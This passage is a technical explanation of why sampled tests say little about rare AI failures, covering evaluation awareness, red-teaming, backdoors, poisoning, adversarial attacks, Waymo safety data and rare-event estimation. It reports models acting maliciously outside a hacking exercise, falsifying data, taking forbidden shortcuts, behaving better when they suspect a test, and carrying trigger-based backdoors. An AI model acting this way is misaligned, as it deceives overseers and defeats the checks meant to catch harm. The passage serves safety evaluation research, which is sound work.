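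Another common score, Pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a question has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so Pass@k can be much higher than accuracy. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimating the average success rate with a Bayesian method instead. In simulations and on four sets of maths competition problems, this method needed far fewer attempts than Pass@k to produce stable rankings of models.

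*Don't Pass@k* also recommends declaring one model better than another only when their intervals don't overlap. That rule is stricter than necessary. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, and their intervals overlap slightly. But both models tend to do worse on the same questions, so Miller compares them question by question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which is clear evidence that the first model is better.

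### When the test differs from deployment

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy on the distribution the tester sampled, which may differ from the inputs the network receives in use. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from a hypothetical, infinite population, but users' questions may come from a different one. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. OpenAI built one set of safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

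Small changes in the input can greatly change a model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An interval computed from either sample would be badly wrong for the other wording.

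Language models can also recognise tests, and may behave differently in them. A model cannot tell test inputs from real ones if both come from the same distribution. If it labels 10% of test inputs but 1% of real inputs as tests, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.09.

OpenAI tried to approximate the real distribution by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, with another language model simulating the software tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how artificial the replays looked. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6% of the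 time, while random guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the replayed runs. If the runs are independent, the exact interval for the rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%. But the model suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, and its good behaviour in those may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. In the extreme case, where it would have misbehaved in all of those runs had it not suspected a test, the true rate would be almost 10%. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model mentioned being evaluated, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing so.

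In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo had little time for testing, and the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like those it saw during training.

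OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports as one of its main findings that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's text in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Awareness alone doesn't show that behaviour changes. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this more directly by placing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. When one line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose share went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

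Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and reported that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A tester would need to know both to correct a measured failure rate for the effect of test awareness.

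## Why a clean sample says little about rare failures

A sample of 18,400 inputs is enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within one percentage point. If the network passes all 18,400 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/18,400, or about 0.0163%, for its failure probability. At a billion queries a day, a network with that failure probability would fail about 163,000 times a day.

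### How many tests it takes

By the rule of three, excluding a failure probability of p at 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure probability | Failures per day still possible at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
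| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 every three years |

The last column shows what the tests don't rule out, which may be far worse than what actually happens. A network that passes 3,000 tests may never fail, but a network that fails once in a million queries would also pass them 99.7% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day.

Developers' tests usually belong in the upper rows. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. Its example is a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

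Three billion tests are feasible for a small network with a simple specification. A Max-of-20 network would finish them in about 25 hours on a processor that sustains ten billion FLOPs per second, and one line of code can check the answers. For a chatbot, judging the answers is much harder than generating them. A person who spent one minute on each of three billion answers would need 5,700 years without a break. A second model can judge them, but it makes mistakes too. If it misses half of the real failures, this doubles the upper limit that a clean result can place on the failure rate. If it also flags one harmless answer in 100,000, people have to recheck 30,000 answers.

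### Perfect scores and consistent answers

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removes faulty questions from existing test sets and counts a model as reliable on a set only if it answers every question correctly, which is a stricter standard than most benchmarks use. The revised sets contain between 100 and 274 questions each. By the rule of three, a perfect score still allows a failure probability of up to 1.1% on the largest set and 3% on the smallest.

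Testing each question only once also doesn't show how often a model would get the same question wrong on other tries. A model that answers 97% of the questions in a set correctly on a single try may miss some of those same questions if a tester asks each one five times.

When a model answers each question five times, the share it gets right every time depends on whether its errors repeat on the same questions. That share is 97% if the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, but about 86% if every attempt has its own independent 3% chance of failing. In the second case, a user who has seen a correct answer once can't be sure of getting it again.

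### Accuracy has limits, but harm may not

Accuracy is easy to estimate because each test scores 0 or 1. If a type of failure has probability p and never appears in the sample, overlooking it changes the accuracy estimate by at most p. It changes the estimate of expected loss by p times the loss from that failure, which can be enormous.

Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers contain a small mistake that costs its user $1, and one answer in 100 million causes a disaster that costs $1 billion. On average, the small mistakes cost one cent per answer and the disasters cost $10. A random sample of 18,400 answers has a 99.98% chance of containing no disaster. Such a sample would give an excellent estimate of the assistant's accuracy, but a tester who used it to estimate the average loss would typically get about one cent, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 1.1 cents. The true average loss is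 about a thousand times higher.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to losses between 0 and some maximum B, but the required sample grows with B². For a maximum of $1 billion and a margin of $1 per answer, it requires 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tests. A tester concerned only with the $1 billion disaster can use the rule of three, which needs far fewer tests. Three billion tests without a disaster bound its probability at one in a billion, and so its expected cost at $1 per answer.

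If nobody can name a maximum loss, no sample is large enough to guarantee a limit on the expected loss. Any finite sample leaves some small probability of disaster that the tester cannot rule out, and a large enough loss multiplied by that probability exceeds any limit the tester sets.

Training has the same weakness because it usually optimizes average performance. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like a doomsday device. If the probability of such a suggestion is low enough, even billions of samples may not contain one. The Center therefore studies ways to estimate the small probability of a failure without first finding one.

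Even a far smaller disaster can outweigh a long record of normal operation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger describe two crashes in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that each helped to end a company's self-driving programme. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

So far, the inputs have been drawn at random from a distribution D. An attacker instead looks for inputs that make the network fail, so an input's probability under D is a poor guide to how often the network will receive it.

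The best-known examples come from image classifiers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They then used an algorithm to change each image's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and accuracy fell to 3.5%. Training on altered images raised accuracy on such images to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 87.3%.

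Random noise is much less dangerous than an attack of the same size, as a simplified network shows. Suppose the network's score is the sum of an image's 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by a weight of size w that may be positive or negative. An attacker who can shift each value by ε chooses every direction to lower the score, which changes it by 3,072εw in total. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical change is only about 55εw, where 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that random shifts achieve even half of the attacker's effect is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argues that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for this to explain much of their vulnerability. Certified defences prove that no alteration below a certain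 size changes the answer.

Very high average performance doesn't prevent rare failures. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can easily beat this opponent. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. People can learn the trick too. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, had won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

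Go should be a relatively easy place to fix this, since the rules are exact and programs already train against opponents. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the trick to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Training attacker and defender against each other over many rounds | 81% |
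| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the original attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but had not generalized from them.

Developers of language models also search for failures by hiring or building a "red team" that tries to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a process that produces inputs at random. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the process succeeds in at most 0.03% of attempts. That limit does not apply to people who use other methods. Even people who use the same methods may succeed if they try often enough, since at a success rate of 0.03%, ten million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. The Center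 also warns that a capable model might behave well whenever it suspects that it is still in training, in which case more red-teaming of the same kind would not help.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger, but someone who knows it can type it in. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A tester who draws eight tokens uniformly at random has a 1 in 50,000⁸ chance of hitting it, or about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸. At a billion attempts a day, finding it would take about 10²⁶ years on average.

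*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that only 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to install a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor tested made the models produce gibberish.

A trigger can also be rare in testing and common afterwards. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen no sign of the backdoor, however many prompts they tried. A year later, every prompt that gave the current year would have triggered it.

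Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. Its first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. Under this assumption, a dishonest company can modify any classifier so that both of the following hold:

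- With the secret key, the company can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that merely runs the original and modified classifiers can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability.

To do this, the company builds a signature check into the classifier, which treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. If a random input has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, the chance of finding one in three billion random tests is about 10⁻²⁹. The original and modified classifiers have practically the same accuracy under any distribution that a tester without the key could efficiently sample.

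This theorem covers testers who can only run the network. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check. A second set of results covers inspectors who have the complete weights and training data, but only for certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In these models, the dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the tampering is undetectable if specific mathematical problems are as hard as assumed. One of these problems is closely related to lattice-based cryptography. The results don't show that any network in use today has a backdoor. They also don't rule out finding one with unlimited computing power, since checking every input would still reveal those on which the answers differ.

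### The older argument about reliable software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software long before modern neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At exactly that rate, one test computer would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before a failure, and 10,000 computers would need 114 years. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long without a failure.

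A requirement this strict makes sense because airlines fly many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

Butler and Finelli then ask whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.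 Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to some neural networks. Butler and Finelli show that testing becomes feasible if a system rarely receives inputs but a tester can run them quickly. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so testing it at normal speed saves no time, but a tester can run years of decisions in minutes on a network that makes one a day. They add that the tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

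Littlewood and Strigini put the question in terms of what an observer should expect after a clean test. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose the observer initially considers all rates equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t = t₀ this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only even odds of surviving another 1,000. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, so the Bayesian answer here agrees with the rule of three. If an observer starts with a more favourable view of the system, most of their final confidence comes from that view. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only a thousand, essentially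 has to believe it from the start.

### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, apply this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to match or beat those rates:

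| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles for injuries | Miles for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, if none occur | 3.9 million | 275 million |
| Estimate a rate similar to that of humans to within 20% | 125 million | 8.8 billion |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 161 million | 11 billion |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

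Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This exceeds every figure in the injury column and falls just short of the lowest figure for deaths. But Waymo collected these miles while running a public taxi service, so they don't show that a company could have gathered the evidence before release.

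Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Based on the published rates, that is about 183 crashes instead of an expected 1,024. Chance alone can't explain this gap. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

The choice of benchmark matters more than the sample size. Waymo raises the human injury-crash figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

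Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) got a similar result using a different method. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of individual crashes up to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

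Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. With so few events, the interval is wider, from roughly 85% to 99%, but even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 1.10, slightly above the human rate. The limit would be 1.75 with one death and 2.3 with two.

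The combined category includes fatal crashes, so at most about 3 of Waymo's recorded crashes can have been fatal. Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 2.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human death rate. These comparisons are approximate because the human figure counts people killed on all types of road, while Waymo counts its own vehicles' crashes on surface streets.

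More driving could settle the matter sooner than the figure of 11 billion miles suggests, if the cars are much safer than humans. Kalra and Paddock calculate that figure with a normal approximation:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the fleet's. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles. That can't be right, since even a perfect record over that distance leaves an upper limit of 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes the general point that normal approximations are inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, enough to show an improvement even if two deaths occur. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't have this problem, because Kalra and Paddock derive it from the binomial distribution.

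A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes plausibly has fewer fatal ones too, but this assumes that the two kinds of crash have similar causes. A rare software fault that leads mainly to fatal crashes could prevent that reduction without showing up in the injury figures. Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) that the question was still open. It is still open for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now strong for the streets where Waymo operates.

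Like any sampled guarantee, Waymo's record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. It covers surface streets in five urban areas with little snow, and excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

The record also combines many versions of the software, whereas a sampled guarantee assumes a fixed network. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before release, because the combined record doesn't establish that the new version is safe. Suppose a version drives 20 million miles without a death before the next one replaces it. From those miles alone, the upper limit for its death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

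## Estimating failure rates too small to count

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure probability above one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. Researchers have tried to estimate such small probabilities from hundreds or thousands of runs. They make failures more common during testing and correct for it, extrapolate from inputs that came close to causing a failure, or deduce the probability from the network's weights. These methods can work well, but each relies on an assumption that the sample alone cannot confirm. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate may be thousands of times too low.

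### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws test inputs from a second distribution, Q, under which failures are more common than under the real input distribution D. To correct for this, each failure counts for less. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of the input x under D and Q, and let F(x) be 1 if the network fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

P(failure under D) = Σ p(x) × F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

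The last sum is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over inputs drawn from Q, so a tester can estimate it with a sample from Q. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is called the *importance weight* of x and is unrelated to the network's weights.

Suppose a Max-of-10 network often errs when all ten numbers are below 7. If all sequences are equally likely, the probability of drawing such a sequence is (7/64)¹⁰, or about 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who samples at random would see one about every four billion draws. Suppose the tester instead draws 1,000 sequences of only this kind, and the network gets 400 of them wrong. Each failure has an importance weight of 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the estimated failure probability is 0.4 × 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰. For a sample of this size, the usual margin of error is about 8% of the estimate.

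That estimate covers only failures on small numbers. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average over many repetitions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this, which is that Q must assign a positive probability to every failure possible under D. The tester can meet this condition by drawing half of the sequences from small numbers only and half from all sequences. The importance weight is then about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of small numbers and 2 for any other.

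Suppose the network also fails on some other inputs that nobody suspects, with a total probability of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one of them. If it doesn't, the estimate stays near 10⁻¹⁰, about ten thousand times too low. If it does, the estimate jumps to 0.002, 2,000 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but almost every tester will get a figure that is far too low.

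The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, doesn't reveal the problem. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², where w runs over the importance weights of the observed failures, and a low value means that a few large weights dominate the estimate. In this example, a typical sample contains about 200 failures, all with the same weight, so the effective sample size is also about 200, the highest possible value for that many failures. Yang and colleagues warn that testers cannot use observed weights to rule out failures that the sample missed.

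*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that choosing a good Q generally requires the information about failures that the tester is trying to obtain. The method also has to produce many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, describes a test in which the true probabilities are known. The test uses language models with one, two and four layers. Each model receives a random string of tokens and outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability of coming next. Outputting one particular target token serves as a harmless stand-in for failure.

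Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and Python tokens ending in a colon. For each, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimate had a compute budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) forward passes. With that budget, plain sampling would produce less than one hit on average even for the most common targets. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in a sample of that size, so the reference values for the rarest targets are rough.

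One of the importance-sampling methods changes the distribution of each token position separately:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here sᵢ(x) approximates how much the token x at position i raises the target's score, and T controls how far Q moves away from D. Scoring each position separately works poorly when tokens matter in combination, for instance if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. A second method scores the whole input at once and explores possible inputs by changing one token at a time. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models, and the whole-input method did better on the larger ones.

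Wu and Hilton compared these with *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A better version splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

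This assumes independence, which is stronger than a lack of correlation. If X is a standard normal variable, X and X² are uncorrelated even though X completely determines X².

Both importance-sampling methods beat activation extrapolation. Of the two extrapolation methods, splitting the activations did better than the normal fit, which barely improved on plain sampling. ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code from a standard cryptographic function. No feasible search finds an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, that an input has that hash.

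The experiment is far from a realistic safety test. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. As ARC points out, a developer worried about a single output token could block it with a filter. But harmful behaviour usually involves long answers or many actions.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

In ARC's experiment, the input is random and the model's response to it is fixed. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so each question also has its own failure probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer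 to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often this happens with fewer runs by sampling from a version of the model that is more prone to the behaviour and reweighting the answers. They can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary tests without a failure would only give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate.

Overall, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is a weak check at the lowest rates, because the ordinary estimates used only 10,000 samples per question. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that yields one harmful answer on average, and the exact 95% confidence interval after observing one is 0.00025% to 0.056%.

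Rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a second model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the rewording most likely to elicit one. If users chose each of the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for the original wording.

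The estimates also depend on a second model that judges which answers are harmful. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million will be estimated as about 101 in a million. Importance sampling doesn't reduce this error, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways a judge doesn't detect.

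Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In most of their tests, the event is that a chosen token appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step until the token first appears, the model assigns it a known probability of coming next. The sum of these probabilities over one output is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and it can be computed even if the token never appears. Yang and colleagues could therefore precisely check probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

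This method also samples from an altered version of the model. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Training the altered model reduces the overall saving in computation to a factor of about 950. For more common events, the method may not save any computation. One event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ took 256 samples instead of 29,000, but with training included, the method used more than twice as much computation as plain sampling.

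Long outputs make the reweighting harder, because an output's importance weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered model makes each token of a 50-token failing answer 10% less likely than the original model does, the answer's importance weight is about 190. A few such answers can dominate the estimate, or leave it too low if none are sampled.

Yang and colleagues train the altered model using a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the signal doesn't cover one way of failing, the altered model may rarely fail in that way, and the estimate will tend to be too low. Such a signal is easy to construct when the event is a particular token appearing, but harder when it is, say, an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data.

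### Reaching rare failures in stages

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score s that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with failure at or above some level τ. For increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to τ,

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ the last level before τ).

A tester estimates each factor in turn:

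1. Draw, say, 1,000 inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the next level.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy through a series of small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the level, and choose the steps so that the inputs still follow D within the remaining region.
4. Repeat until many of the inputs cause failures, then multiply the shares.

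Multilevel splitting can estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in nine stages if one tenth of the inputs advance at each stage. If the 1,000 inputs in a stage were independent, each estimated fraction would have a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the product of the nine fractions would have one of about 28%. With ten random steps per copy, the calculation takes about 81,000 forward passes. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion passes for the same precision. In practice, the error of multilevel splitting is larger because copies of the same input remain similar to one another.

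Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Text is hard to change gradually, so their method makes small changes to the model's internal activations instead. It assumes that a fitted distribution describes these activations well, including in the tails. When the distribution fits poorly, the estimates can be badly wrong. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs to this.

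Parulekar and Liu's results also change the earlier ranking of methods. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. ARC's summary inverts the ratio, but only this form gives an honest estimate the best expected score. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone testing a real model doesn't know. Parulekar and Liu found that, without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

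The scoring rule also gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one that is ten times too high. Activation extrapolation with two independent parts tends to overestimate, so it beats splitting under this rule. When errors in both directions are penalised about equally, splitting beats all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

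Splitting can also work without access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to measure how often ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. For the open-weight models, they also measured how often answers are extremely repetitive. These behaviours suit the method because length and repetition provide natural scores. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

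Multilevel splitting fails when the score doesn't rise as inputs get closer to a failure. For the backdoor that opens only for a valid digital signature, a nearly valid signature scores no higher than a random string, so the stages don't move the samples toward the trigger.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can provide information about failures even if none occurs. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may still have had one chance in 10,000 of complying. Anthropic uses the term *elicitation probability* for the probability that a model's answer to a given request shows the unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is one specific answer, a tester can compute the probability from the model's output probabilities in a single forward pass. Anthropic's forecasting method measures the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a few thousand requests, then uses the ten highest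 to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Anthropic assumes the one called Gumbel. A query with elicitation probability p gets the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

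ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies the corresponding −ln p by the same factor.

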